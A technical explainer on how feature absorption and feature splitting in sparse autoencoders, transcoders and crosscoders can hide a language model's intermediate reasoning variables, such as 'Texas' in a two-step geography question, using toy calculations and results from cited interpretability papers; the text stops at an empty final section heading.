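# Feature absorption and splitting as obstacles to finding intermediate reasoning variables

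## Intermediate variables and the sparse dictionaries used to find them

Sparse dictionaries are tools from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computation inside it. They break a language model's internal activity into parts that a person can read, and researchers often use them to find out what a model works out on the way to an answer. Feature absorption and feature splitting are two faults of these dictionaries, and either can make a step look absent when the model took it.

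A model can answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" by working out that Dallas is in Texas and then finding the capital of Texas. Texas is then an *intermediate variable*, a quantity that the model computes from its input and uses to compute its answer. A model could also answer "Austin" directly, if training had stored a link from "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin". Both methods give the same output, so researchers have to look inside the model to tell which one it used. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, using this same question, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

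### Decodable, used, and covered by a latent

The claim that a model "has" Texas while it answers could mean that an analyst can decode Texas from the activations (the numbers a network computes on a given input), that the model uses it, or that a dictionary has a latent for it. These claims need different evidence, and one can be true when another is false.

Researchers usually test whether a concept is decodable by training a linear probe, a linear classifier that learns from labelled examples to predict the concept from the activations. A good score shows only that the activations contain the information. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that even networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, make broad families of functions of their input linearly decodable.

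Showing that a model uses a concept requires an intervention, in which researchers change the part of the activations that carries the concept and see whether the answer changes. A neuron can detect a concept but have little effect on the model's output. In experiments that Shi and colleagues review, single neurons detected French text. Switching off one such neuron raised the prediction error by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion.

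A latent is one unit of a sparse dictionary, a separate network that researchers train on a model's activations after the model itself is trained. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) explain in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* that neurons are parts of the model, whereas latents only approximate what is in it. A model may well use a concept that has no latent. Even a latent that has the right direction can be useless as a detector. Shi and colleagues report a synthetic test by Bal (2026) in which some latents matched the direction of a known feature but stayed at zero whenever that feature was present.

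Many papers call latents "features", which blurs the difference between the two. Strictly, a *feature* is a concept that the model itself represents, and testing is needed to establish whether a given latent matches one.

### Layers, positions and directions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector of numbers for each token position. That vector is the *residual stream*. The model passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from other positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on one position at a time. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the update for layer $l$ and token position $t$ in two steps, which in shortened form are

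$$x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} = x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,t)} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}^{(l,h)}, \qquad x_{\text{pre}}^{(l+1,t)} = x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\big(x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)}\big),$$

where the sum runs over the attention heads $h$. Every part adds its output to what is already there. The stream at any point is therefore the token's starting vector plus everything that earlier parts have written.

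An intermediate variable is thus present only at particular layers and token positions. "Texas" might first appear at the position of "Dallas" in one layer, and attention might copy it some layers later to the final position, where the model produces its answer. An analyst who looks anywhere else will not find it.

Most work in the field assumes that a feature is a direction in the space of activations. An activation $h$ is then roughly a weighted sum,

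$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i,$$

in which $\phi_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $\alpha_i$ its strength on the present input. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, treat this as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and there are apparent exceptions. Some models seem to lay out the days of the week around a circle, for instance, which takes two dimensions.

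Models also seem to represent more features than they have dimensions, so some of the features' directions must overlap. This is called *superposition*. Shi and colleagues give a small example in which two features, each either 0 or 1, share a single number $h = f_1 - f_2$. If $h$ is positive, only $f_1$ is present, and if it is negative, only $f_2$ is. When both are present they cancel, so $h$ is 0, just as it is when neither is present. The scheme works because features are rare. If each is present 5% of the time, independently of the other, reading the sign of $h$ recovers about 95% of each feature's variance. A linear readout can explain at most half of that variance, however rare the features are. A linear probe's failure to find a feature is therefore weak evidence that the feature is absent, too.

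### The sparse autoencoder

If only a few features out of a great many are present on any one token, then a method that rebuilds each activation from a few entries in a long list of directions has some chance of recovering them. It also needs nobody to name the features beforehand, as a probe does. The standard method is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE). Given an activation $h$, it computes

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

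The vector $z$ has one entry for each latent, usually far more entries than $h$, and $\hat{h}$ is the reconstruction of $h$. In the simplest case, the nonlinearity $\sigma$ is a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Row $i$ of the encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ determines how strongly latent $i$ activates, and column $i$ of the decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that latent $i$ adds to the reconstruction. These are different vectors, and the equations do not guarantee that a latent activates whenever its decoder direction is present in $h$.

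Training minimises, on average over many activations,

$$\mathcal{L} = \|h - \hat{h}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1 .$$

The first term measures how far the reconstruction is from the original. The second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by $\lambda$. Neither term depends on whether the latents match concepts a person would recognise. Researchers hope that training for sparse reconstruction will produce such latents, and it often does.

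Researchers want to limit the number of active latents, called L0. Papers report its average over many tokens, and a lower L0 means a sparser dictionary. But L0 changes in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and cannot guide training. The original recipe therefore uses a substitute, penalising L1, the sum of the sizes of the activations. Training could lower L1 without increasing sparsity by shrinking every activation and lengthening the decoder columns to compensate, so researchers usually fix the columns at length one. Even then, the penalty biases activations downwards when a feature is clearly present.

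Newer designs control sparsity more directly. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest values on each token and sets the rest to zero. Barez and colleagues give 32 to 150 as the usual range for $k$. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent and sets values below it to zero. Both designs create additional ways for a latent to be inactive. Under TopK, a "Texas" latent can be set to zero because $k$ other latents have larger values on that token, and under JumpReLU, a real but weak signal can fall below the threshold.

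Researchers choose the number of latents, so it is not a count of anything in the model. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, a public collection of more than 400 SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, comes with a warning that many latents probably overlap and that a dictionary of 30 million latents would not establish that there are 30 million features.

A *transcoder* is similar to an SAE, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so its latents describe a step of computation instead of a state. In a *cross-layer transcoder* (CLT), each latent takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. A *crosscoder* encodes the activations of several layers, or of several models, into one shared set of latents and reconstructs each layer with a separate decoder. All three have sparse latents, which analysts interpret much as they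 do those of an SAE.

### Precision, recall and the strongest examples

To find out what a latent stands for, researchers run the model over a large body of text, collect passages on which the latent is most active, and look for what the passages have in common. Often a second language model examines the passages and writes a description of what they share.

Two numbers describe how well a latent tracks the concept in its description:

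$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{positions where the latent is active and the concept is present}}{\text{positions where the latent is active}}$$

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{positions where the latent is active and the concept is present}}{\text{positions where the concept is present}}$$

Suppose a model represents Texas at 100 positions in a text, and a "Texas" latent is active at 60 positions, 58 of which are among those 100. The latent's precision is 97% and its recall is 58%.

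The strongest examples all come from positions where the latent is active, so reading them gives a fair idea of precision, at least for strong activations. However many the analyst reads, none will come from the 42 positions where the concept was present but the latent was inactive. A latent with 58% recall could therefore have the same strongest examples as one with 100% recall.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found such a case in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, while studying how SAEs represent the first letter of a word. One latent activates on most tokens that begin with S. Its F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) is 0.81, and anyone who read its examples would label it "starts with S". But it does not activate on the token "short", even though the model can spell the word and a linear probe detects its first letter. Across the Gemma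 Scope SAEs, first-letter latents in dictionaries with a low L0 tended to have high precision and low recall, so their examples looked tidier but they missed more tokens. Dictionaries with a high L0 tended to show the reverse.

The problem extends beyond spelling. Tian and colleagues measured what they call sensitivity, a form of recall that needs no description of the latent. They gave a language model 15 passages that activate a latent, had it write 10 new ones with the same content, and counted how many of the new passages activated the latent. Of 1,347 latents from a million-latent SAE for Gemma 2 2B that scored at least 0.9 on an automatic interpretability test, 82 activated on at most half of the new passages, and 23 on at most a fifth. Bad imitations do not explain the failures, since blinded human judges rated 79% of the passages that failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable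 from its real examples, compared with 83% for further real examples.

Those 82 are only about 6% of the latents, but the test is lenient. The new passages imitate passages on which the latent was already active, so the test may miss cases that never occur among a latent's examples (as "short" would not for the S latent). Before the test, Tian and colleagues had also removed about four fifths of the original sample by filtering out rare latents and those that did not respond reliably to shortened passages.

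### What a silent latent leaves open

When no latent for X is active, it is easy but often wrong to conclude that the model did not compute X.

The inference is safe only if the latent's recall is close to perfect. Let $p$ be the probability that the model computed X, as the analyst judged it before looking, and let $r$ be the latent's recall. If the latent almost never activates when X is absent, then after seeing it silent the analyst should believe in X with probability

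$$P(X \mid \text{silent}) = \frac{p\,(1-r)}{p\,(1-r) + (1-p)} .$$

Suppose the probability that the step is present starts at 80%. If a latent with 95% recall does not fire, that probability falls to 17%. With the 58% recall from the example above, it falls only to 63%, so the step is still more likely than not to be present. An analyst who has read only the strongest examples cannot tell which figure applies.

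The latent can stay inactive when the variable is present for several different reasons. One is that its label may be wrong. People readily see patterns in examples. In a study by Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) that Shi and colleagues discuss, annotators saw a pattern in the top examples of 80% of a model's own coordinates and 82% of randomly chosen directions, but in only 14% of random sets of sentences. When Tian and colleagues added automatic descriptions to their prompts, the new passages became less likely to activate the latent, and the descriptions they inspected were sometimes too general. A latent labeled "Texas" may respond only to Texan sports teams, so its inactivity on a question about capitals would be weak evidence that the variable is absent.

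The variable may also be held at another layer or position. Shi and colleagues note that in Gemma-2-2B, information about a word's first letter has moved to the final token by about layer 18. An analyst who examined only the word's own position from that layer on could conclude that the model never computed the letter.

Or the dictionary may have failed to capture the feature, which leaves it in the reconstruction error $h - \hat{h}$. Some of this error is systematic. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which adding latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one cut the smaller one's squared error by about 10%, so the smaller one had missed something a dictionary can learn. They also cite work in which a linear regression on the activation predicted part of the error, with an average $R^2$ between 0.15 and 0.72 depending on the dictionary.

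In feature splitting, several latents divide a concept among them. For example, one might cover Texan cities and another Texan politics. An analyst who checks only one latent can find it inactive while another represents the variable.

In feature absorption, which is harder to notice, the latent for a specific concept takes on the direction of a more general one. For example, a "Dallas" latent would add the Texas direction to the reconstruction along with its own, and the "Texas" latent would not activate when Dallas was present. Measuring recall offers little protection against this because the misses are not spread evenly. A "Texas" latent could activate on 95% of the Texas cases in a large body of text and still miss every prompt about Dallas.

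## How a sparsity penalty folds a general feature into specific ones

Absorption lowers a sparse autoencoder's training loss because it reduces the number of active latents without making the reconstruction worse. It can happen whenever one feature implies another, and a calculation with two features shows why.

### One latent instead of two

Let the orthogonal unit vectors $p$ and $c$ be the directions of a parent feature and a child feature. The child occurs only with the parent, so an activation (ignoring all other features) is $0$, $p$ or $p+c$. In a toy model that Chanin and colleagues built, the parent is present on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%, so the parent occurs without the child on 20%.

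A *faithful* dictionary has one column for each feature, $p$ and $c$, and needs two active latents to rebuild $p+c$. An *absorbed* dictionary has the columns $p$ and $(p+c)/\sqrt{2}$, where dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ gives the second column length one. It rebuilds $p+c$ with a single latent at strength $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$.

| Activation | Share of inputs | Faithful: active latents | Faithful: L1 | Absorbed: active latents | Absorbed: L1 |
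|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0$ | 75% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $p$ | 20% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $p+c$ | 5% | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Average | | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.27 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every input exactly, so the reconstruction term is zero for each and their losses differ only in the sparsity penalty. The absorbed dictionary has the lower loss whether the penalty counts active latents (L0) or sums their strengths (L1).

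If the child's rate is $q$, absorption lowers L0 by $q$ and L1 by $(2-\sqrt{2})\,q$, or about $0.59q$. Neither reduction depends on the parent's rate, so the sparsity penalty favours absorption more strongly for a common child than for a rare one.

Absorption also reduces the L1 penalty when $p$ and $c$ are not orthogonal. If the angle between them is $\theta$, then $p+c$ has length $2\cos(\theta/2)$, and absorption reduces the penalty by $q\,(2 - 2\cos(\theta/2))$, which is positive unless the two directions coincide. No other dictionary with unit-length columns can reconstruct the activations exactly with a lower penalty, because the L1 penalty of an exact reconstruction is at least the length of the activation, and the absorbed dictionary reaches that minimum on every input.

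### A clean decoder and an encoder with an exception

The encoder has to produce these activations. For the parent's latent it must give 1 on $p$ and 0 on $p+c$, and the row $p-c$ does so:

$$(p-c)\cdot p = 1, \qquad (p-c)\cdot(p+c) = 1 - 1 = 0.$$

The child latent's row, $\sqrt{2}\,c$, gives 0 on $p$ and $\sqrt{2}$ on $p+c$. The parent's latent now fires only when the parent feature is present without the child.

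The parent latent's decoder column is still exactly $p$. An analyst who compared that column with a linear probe for the parent could find a perfect match, and all of the latent's strongest examples would contain the parent. Its precision is 100%. Its recall is 80% overall, but 100% on inputs without the child and zero on inputs with it. The "starts with S" latent in Gemma-2-2B that does not fire on "short" has the same kind of gap in recall.

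Interventions on the parent's latent can mislead in the same way. On the input $p+c$ this latent is already at zero, so switching it off changes nothing, and a researcher might conclude that the model doesn't use the parent there. Switching off the child's latent removes both directions, so any effect on the model's answer could come from the parent's direction, even though the latent's label mentions only the child.

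Absorption leaves one trace in the weights. In the faithful dictionary, each latent's encoder row and decoder column point in the same direction. In the absorbed dictionary, their cosine similarity is 0.71 for both latents. If eight children at right angles to one another had each absorbed the parent, the parent's encoder row would be $p$ minus all eight child directions, and its similarity to the decoder column would fall to 0.33. Chanin and colleagues suggest that this asymmetry might help detect absorption, but they caution that it may have other causes.

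### From independent features to nested ones

The toy experiment tested whether training finds the absorbed solution. Chanin and colleagues placed four features at right angles in a 50-dimensional space, each with a strength of 1 when present. One feature was present in 25% of activations, and the other three were each present in 5%. They trained an SAE with four latents and an L1 penalty on 100 million activations.

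When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four, with matching encoder rows and decoder columns. The researchers then changed only the co-occurrence, so that one of the 5% features (the child) appeared only when the 25% feature (the parent) did, at the same overall rate as before. The parent's latent kept its clean decoder column but stopped activating when the child was present, and the child's latent took on the sum of both features' directions. The latents for the other two features were as accurate as before.

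This result is good evidence that nesting causes absorption. There was a latent for every feature and plenty of room in the space, so neither a shortage of latents nor superposition can explain it.

The paper also gives an analytical proof, which follows a path from the faithful dictionary to the absorbed one. A number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption. The parent's latent has encoder row $p-\delta c$ and decoder column $p$. The child's latent has encoder row $c$ and decoder column $c+\delta p$. On the input $p+c$ their activations are $1-\delta$ and $1$, and the reconstruction is

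$$(1-\delta)\,p + (c+\delta p) = p+c,$$

which is exact for every $\delta$. The average L1 cost is $0.20 + 0.05\,(2-\delta)$ with the toy model's rates. It falls steadily from 0.30 at $\delta=0$ to 0.25 at $\delta=1$.

That last figure is lower than the 0.27 in the table because the child's column in the proof has length $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ instead of one. A longer column needs a smaller activation, which makes absorption look somewhat cheaper than it is when researchers fix the columns' length. With the column rescaled to length one, the L1 cost of the input $p+c$ becomes

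$$(1-\delta)+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}.$$

This still decreases along the whole path, from 2 to 1.41, so the proof's conclusion holds after the correction. The loss never rises on the way from the faithful dictionary to the absorbed one, so gradient descent could lower the loss by moving away from the faithful dictionary even if training started there.

Replacing the L1 penalty does not remove the incentive for absorption. Another toy experiment used a BatchTopK SAE, which keeps the largest activations across a whole batch. Here $k$ is the average number of active latents per input. Ten of the twelve features in the data were independent, and each was present 15% of the time. The other two were a parent, present 40% of the time, and a child, present in 60% of the parent's cases. With $k=2$, the SAE showed the same absorption pattern.

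An average input contains 2.14 of the true features, slightly more than the two latents available. Folding the parent into the child's latent reduces the average number of latents needed to 1.90. This suggests that absorption occurs because it improves reconstruction under a fixed budget.

### Partial absorption

An absorbed latent adds $p$ and $c$ in a fixed ratio, which is exact only if the relative strength of the two features is constant. Feature strengths in a real model probably vary. To imitate this, Chanin and colleagues let the parent's strength vary around 1 and kept the child's at 1. Their sample activations, rearranged, are shown below.

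| Parent's strength | Child's strength | Parent's latent | Child's latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

In *partial absorption*, the parent's latent still activates when the child is present, but only weakly, and below a certain strength it does not activate at all.

The numbers in the table imply that the child's decoder column is roughly $0.62p + 0.79c$. At an activation of 1.27, it supplies all of the child and about 0.78 of the parent. The parent's latent supplies the rest, which is 0.22 when the parent's strength is 1.00 and 0.12 when it is 0.90. When the parent's strength is 0.75, the child's latent supplies slightly too much of the parent. Activations cannot be negative, so the parent's latent cannot subtract the excess and stays at zero.

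A weak activation can mislead an analyst as much as no activation. The parent had the same strength in the first two rows, but its latent was less than a quarter as active in the second. If the dictionary were a JumpReLU SAE with a threshold above 0.22 for that latent, the remaining activation would be set to zero. The latent's strongest examples would come almost entirely from inputs without the child.

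Absorption does not require perfect nesting either. In a further variant, the child appeared with the parent 95% of the time and alone the other 5%. The parent's latent activated at 0.67 when both were present, compared with 1.00 when the parent occurred by itself. The child's column had tilted about 0.3 of the way towards the parent, so when the child appeared alone, the reconstruction wrongly included about 0.3 of the parent.

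Suppose the child's column tilts towards $p$ by a small angle $\varphi$. On inputs with both features, the L1 penalty falls by about $\varphi$. On inputs with the child alone, the squared error is about $\varphi^2$. For a small enough tilt, the reduction in penalty exceeds the error, however weak the penalty is, so an L1 penalty produces some absorption even when the child sometimes occurs alone. A penalty that only counts active latents doesn't fall with a partial tilt, because both latents remain active until the parent latent's activation reaches zero.

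### What an optimal dictionary can contain

Real dictionaries have thousands of latents with overlapping directions, so a calculation for one pair might not apply to them. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) derives a more general result: conditions that any dictionary must meet if no small change can improve it. He assumes the usual loss with an L1 penalty and columns of length one, but nothing about how the data arose.

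For two latents, his condition relates the angle between their columns to their pattern of activity. Take the activation of latent 2, subtract its average, and rescale the result so that its lowest value is $-1$. Then note the range of values it takes while latent 1 is silent. The dictionary can be optimal only if

$$-\cos\theta_{12} \in \text{that range}.$$

Suppose latent 2 is active on 5% of inputs, always at strength 1. Its rescaled value is $-1$ when inactive and $19$ when active. If the latents are independent, latent 2 takes both values while latent 1 is inactive, so the range is $-1$ to $19$ and every angle is allowed. If latent 2 is active only when latent 1 is, its only value while latent 1 is inactive is $-1$. The condition then requires $\cos\theta_{12}=1$, so the two columns must be identical.

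An optimal dictionary therefore never contains a latent that is active only when another is active, whatever the angle between them. Absorption satisfies this condition by turning such a nested pair into two latents that are never active together. Feature splitting satisfies it in a similar way, by replacing the general latent with specific ones. The training objective thus rules out a "Texas" latent that is active every time a "Dallas" latent is, even though an analyst might expect one.

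Dorrell checked this on an SAE trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. He tested some 14 million pairings of the roughly 3,700 latents that were active often enough, and found no violations on the kind of text used for training. Violations did appear when he ran the same SAE on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, and they tended to be nested pairs. For example, a latent that responded to French loan words in English text was active far more widely on French Wikipedia, including every time a certain grammatical latent was active. This suggests that training had removed nested pairs on the training text, and that they can return on other text.

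Nesting also distorts a dictionary that has no latent for the child. Dorrell shows that an optimal dictionary with a "dog" latent but no "labrador" latent must mix some of the labrador direction into "dog", even if the two directions are at right angles. With the toy model's rates, the single column that reconstructs best contains about a quarter as much of $c$ as of $p$. A parent's latent may therefore fire whenever the parent is present and still have a direction contaminated by the child.

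His conditions are necessary but not sufficient for an optimum, and they apply to an idealised encoder that can assign any non-negative activations. This idealisation is harmless for a single nested pair, since the encoder rows given earlier produce the required activations, but an ordinary encoder may not be able to do the same for thousands of overlapping features.

In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) extend the analysis to transcoders and crosscoders by writing all of these methods as one optimisation problem. They show that a dictionary can reach zero reconstruction loss without recovering any true features. They also argue that hierarchies of concepts produce absorption at *partial minima*, solutions that cannot be improved by changing the encoder alone or the decoder alone. In a simpler example of a partial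 minimum, training stalls with one latent responding to two unrelated features while a second latent never activates.

Their analysis uses an approximate loss that weights each feature by how often it occurs alone. A strictly nested child never occurs alone, so this approximation does not directly describe the pair $p$ and $p+c$. The simple comparison of sparsity penalties does not need the approximation, and it carries over to transcoders because it depends only on decoder columns and activations. It holds equally whether $p$ and $c$ are directions in an MLP's input or its output.

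### Training that never reaches the optimum

All of this theory describes low-loss solutions, which actual training may not find. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) provides the clearest counter-evidence. Plascencia trained SAEs on much more crowded data, with 256 features packed into 64 dimensions and up to about eight present at once, and varied the share of features that belonged to nested pairs.

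Across 200 training runs in ten settings, no SAE recovered the full set of features, and none produced a latent that merged two of them. The SAEs ended up in what he calls a *diffuse phase*. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the best match for a typical feature had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 to 0.7, and 10 to 28 times as many latents were active as the true features required. Doubling the training time in one setting made almost no difference. Another 3,300 runs with a more standard training method, covering all 165 combinations of settings, also produced no full recoveries and no merges.

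The theoretical optimum for two nested features merges them, so Plascencia concludes that trained SAEs need not reach that optimum. This is a fair reason not to treat the theory as a prediction about every dictionary. It is weaker evidence that nesting is harmless, because the SAEs also failed when there were no nested pairs, and absorption cannot occur in a dictionary that has no recognisable latent for the parent feature.

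His setup also reduced the benefit of absorption. A nested child appeared on only one input in 1,024, so at a given penalty strength, merging it lowered the sparsity loss by about one-fiftieth as much as in the toy model of Chanin and colleagues. His dictionaries were also much denser than published ones. Between a quarter and a half of their latents were active on a typical input, whereas the Gemma Scope SAE with the "short" example has about 59 active out of roughly 16,000.

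### HiPACE and the opposite kind of collapse

Under a strong enough penalty, the specific latents can disappear instead of the general one. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calculates when this happens. The paper also uses "absorption" for this collapse of children into a shared parent direction, which is the reverse of a child's latent taking over the parent.

In their model, a family has a parent direction $v$ and several children. Child $i$ has the direction $u_i = v + \alpha r_i$, where $r_i$ is the part that belongs to that child alone and $\alpha$ is its size. All the $r_i$ are at right angles to $v$ and to one another. When $k$ children are active, the activation is

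$$x = k\,v + \alpha \sum_{i \text{ active}} r_i .$$

The loss is the squared error plus $\lambda$ for each active latent. A dictionary of children, with columns $u_i$, rebuilds $x$ exactly using $k$ latents, at a cost of $\lambda k$. A dictionary with only the parent $v$ uses one latent but loses everything particular to the children, at a cost of $\alpha^2 k + \lambda$. The parent alone is at least as cheap when $\alpha^2 k + \lambda \le \lambda k$, which for $k \ge 2$ means

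$$\lambda \ge \lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

With two active children the boundary is $2\alpha^2$, with four it is about $1.33\alpha^2$, and with many it approaches $\alpha^2$. With only one active child, using the parent alone never gives a lower loss. A position that represents Dallas and no other Texan city would have only one active child, so this kind of collapse is less of a concern there.

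Even on the side of the boundary that favors the dictionary of children, the parent has no separate latent, because each column already contains $v$. A faithful dictionary, with one column for $v$ and one for each $r_i$, would need $k+1$ latents for an exact reconstruction, so its penalty would always be $\lambda$ higher than that of the dictionary of children. The same reduction in penalty drives absorption in the two-feature example.

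Zhang and colleagues tested the formula on synthetic data in 30 combinations of family size and $\alpha^2$. In an exact comparison of losses, the switch fell within 15% of the predicted boundary in all 30. Because the formula is derived from these same losses, this result mostly confirms that it still works when $k$ varies from sample to sample. In a harder test, trained TopK SAEs switched within one step of the predicted budget in 12 of 16 combinations. The four exceptions all had families of 16 children, where the dictionaries kept a parent latent alongside latents for the children's own parts.

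The evidence from a real model is less direct. In Pythia-160m, a small open language model, the researchers' preregistered measure failed. They had predicted a correlation of $-0.6$ or lower but found $+0.41$, which they traced to differences in family size. They then developed a second measure, based on how closely decoder columns match parent and child directions. They fixed it before testing it on new word families, where it gave correlations of $-0.61$ and $-0.91$ at two layers. These results cover only one model, and the formula's $k$ counts active children rather than family size.

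The two meanings of "absorption" matter when comparing results. A dictionary could keep a latent for every child feature, and so show no absorption in HiPACE's sense, while the parent latent failed to fire on any of them. Zhang and colleagues distinguish their structural question from the skipped cases that Chanin and colleagues measured, and attribute those cases to the dynamics of the L1 penalty. The BatchTopK experiment suggests this explanation is too narrow, since absorption appeared there without an L1 penalty.

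### Why intermediate variables make natural parents

None of these experiments tested a step of reasoning. But absorption depends on nesting, and intermediate variables are normally nested, so it is reasonable to infer that they are at particular risk of being absorbed.

An intermediate variable usually has the same value for many different inputs. For example, Dallas, Houston and El Paso all lead to Texas, so each city implies the state but not the reverse. If a model represents both the city and the state at the same layer and token position, "Texas" is a parent and each city is a child. The variable is useful to the model because many inputs can share one later step, but this many-to-one structure also lets a sparse dictionary fold the variable into latents for the inputs.

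This overlap is likely because the residual stream is additive. After an MLP reads "Dallas" and writes "Texas" at the same position, both directions remain there unless a later component cancels the "Dallas" direction.

The errors would also fall on the famous cities that researchers tend to choose for their prompts, because a city must be common enough to have its own latent before that latent can absorb anything. Suppose a model represents Texas at 1,000 positions in some text, and 700 of them mention one of twenty well-known cities that have their own latents. If all twenty latents fully absorbed the Texas direction, the "Texas" latent would be active at only the other 300 positions, though its label would still look right.

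This inference can fail or weaken, for example when the model represents the city and the state in different places. If attention copies only "Texas" to the final position, there is no "Dallas" feature there to absorb it. But if the model has already computed "Austin" at that position, a latent for that answer could absorb the Texas direction in the same way.

For full absorption, the model must also represent Texas whenever it represents Dallas, which doesn't follow from Dallas being in Texas. A model might compute the state only when a question requires it, so a sentence about a football match could activate Dallas without Texas. Some mentions of "Dallas" refer to the television series. The features would then be imperfectly nested, and the toy experiments suggest that absorption would be partial, with the "Texas" latent firing weakly instead of not at all.

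Other variables depend on several parts of the input. In an addition problem, whether to carry a 1 depends on both digits in a column, so a feature for one digit does not usually imply the carry. Absorption would require a latent for the combination, such as "7 plus 8", which a dictionary may lack if the combination is rare.

Whether merging helps a transcoder depends on what the MLP writes. If the MLP writes only the Texas direction for every Texan city, its output contains no separate child direction, and merging does not reduce the sparsity penalty. If it also writes other facts about Dallas at the same position, the output again has the form $p+c$, and one latent can cover both the state and those facts.

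## How one variable is divided among several latents

A variable can also lack its own latent because a dictionary has divided it among several. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) first described this splitting, in dictionaries trained on a one-layer language model. A small dictionary had one latent for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. A larger dictionary had three latents for the same text, one that activated on letters, one on digits, and one on strings that encode ordinary text (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025, *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*).

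A person might have predicted the division into letters and digits, but probably not the latent for encoded text. This matters because an analyst can search for all the parts of a split only if they are easy to guess or some method finds them.

In a Gemma Scope SAE for the first layer of Gemma-2-2B, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 105, Chanin and colleagues found two latents that align with a linear probe for words that begin with L. One activates on tokens with a lowercase "l" and the other on tokens with an uppercase "L". This split is easy to guess, so an analyst who found one latent would soon think of looking for the other.

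### Why extra latents lower the loss

Dividing a concept among several latents doesn't by itself lower the loss. Suppose a concept always adds the same direction $p$, and two latents with decoder column $p$ are each active on a different half of the cases. They reconstruct the activations as well as one latent would, with the same L0 and L1. The extra latent helps only if the cases differ in some other way.

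Suppose the concept comes in $n$ varieties, only one of which is present at a time. Variety $i$ gives the activation $p + c_i$, where $p$ and all the $c_i$ are unit vectors at right angles to one another. Three possible dictionaries compare as follows.

| Columns | Number of latents | Squared error | Active latents | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ alone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $p$ and every $c_i$ | $n+1$ | 0 | 2 | 2 |
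| $(p+c_i)/\sqrt{2}$ for every $i$ | $n$ | 0 | 1 | 1.41 |

A dictionary with room for only one latent can't distinguish the varieties of a variable, which leaves some reconstruction error. A larger dictionary can remove this error by giving each variety its own latent, without activating a second latent on any input. The general latent disappears because keeping it would add an extra active latent on every input.

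Absorption produces the same saving. Whether a concept is split or absorbed depends on how many of its varieties are common enough to have their own latents. If all of them are, the concept is split and no general latent remains. If only some are, a general latent remains for the rest but doesn't fire on the common ones. A "Texas" variable could be both split among several latents for groups of lesser-known cities and absorbed by the latents for Dallas and Houston.

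Splitting can also happen when concepts are not nested. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes independently. A dictionary of six latents, one for each colour and each shape, represents a blue square with two active latents, while a dictionary of nine, one for each combination, uses only one. The larger dictionary is sparser, but it has no single latent for "blue", which is divided among the latents for blue squares, blue circles and blue triangles. The number of combinations grows quickly (two features with 50 values each have 2,500), so a dictionary only has room for latents for the common ones.

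### Counting splits with k-sparse probes

To measure splitting, Chanin and colleagues used *k-sparse probes*, which are linear probes that read only $k$ latents. For each letter, they first trained a probe on all of an SAE's latents with an L1 penalty, which pushes most of the probe's weights towards zero. They kept the $k$ latents with the largest weights and trained an ordinary probe on those alone. They repeated this for every $k$ from 1 to 15 and recorded the F1 score on held-out words.

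The researchers counted a split whenever adding a latent to the probe raised F1 by more than 0.03. For the letter L, F1 rose sharply when the probe used two latents instead of one, as expected if one latent covers uppercase L and the other lowercase. For N, F1 stayed roughly the same. The researchers chose the threshold after inspecting such examples, in which real splits raised F1 by between 0.05 and 0.1.

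Among the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, splits were more frequent in those with a lower L0. This fits the calculation above, since a tighter limit on active latents makes it more useful to represent a concept and a specific variety of it with a single latent.

The method needs labelled examples of the concept but no guess at its parts, so it can find splits the analyst didn't expect. It works less well when a concept is split among many latents. Suppose 50 latents divide a concept's cases equally and are never active without the concept. Any $k$ of them then have an F1 of $2k/(50+k)$. The eighth latent raises F1 by 0.030 and the ninth by 0.029, so a count that stopped at the first gain below the threshold would end with eight latents, which together cover 16% of the cases.

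### What a union of latents can recover

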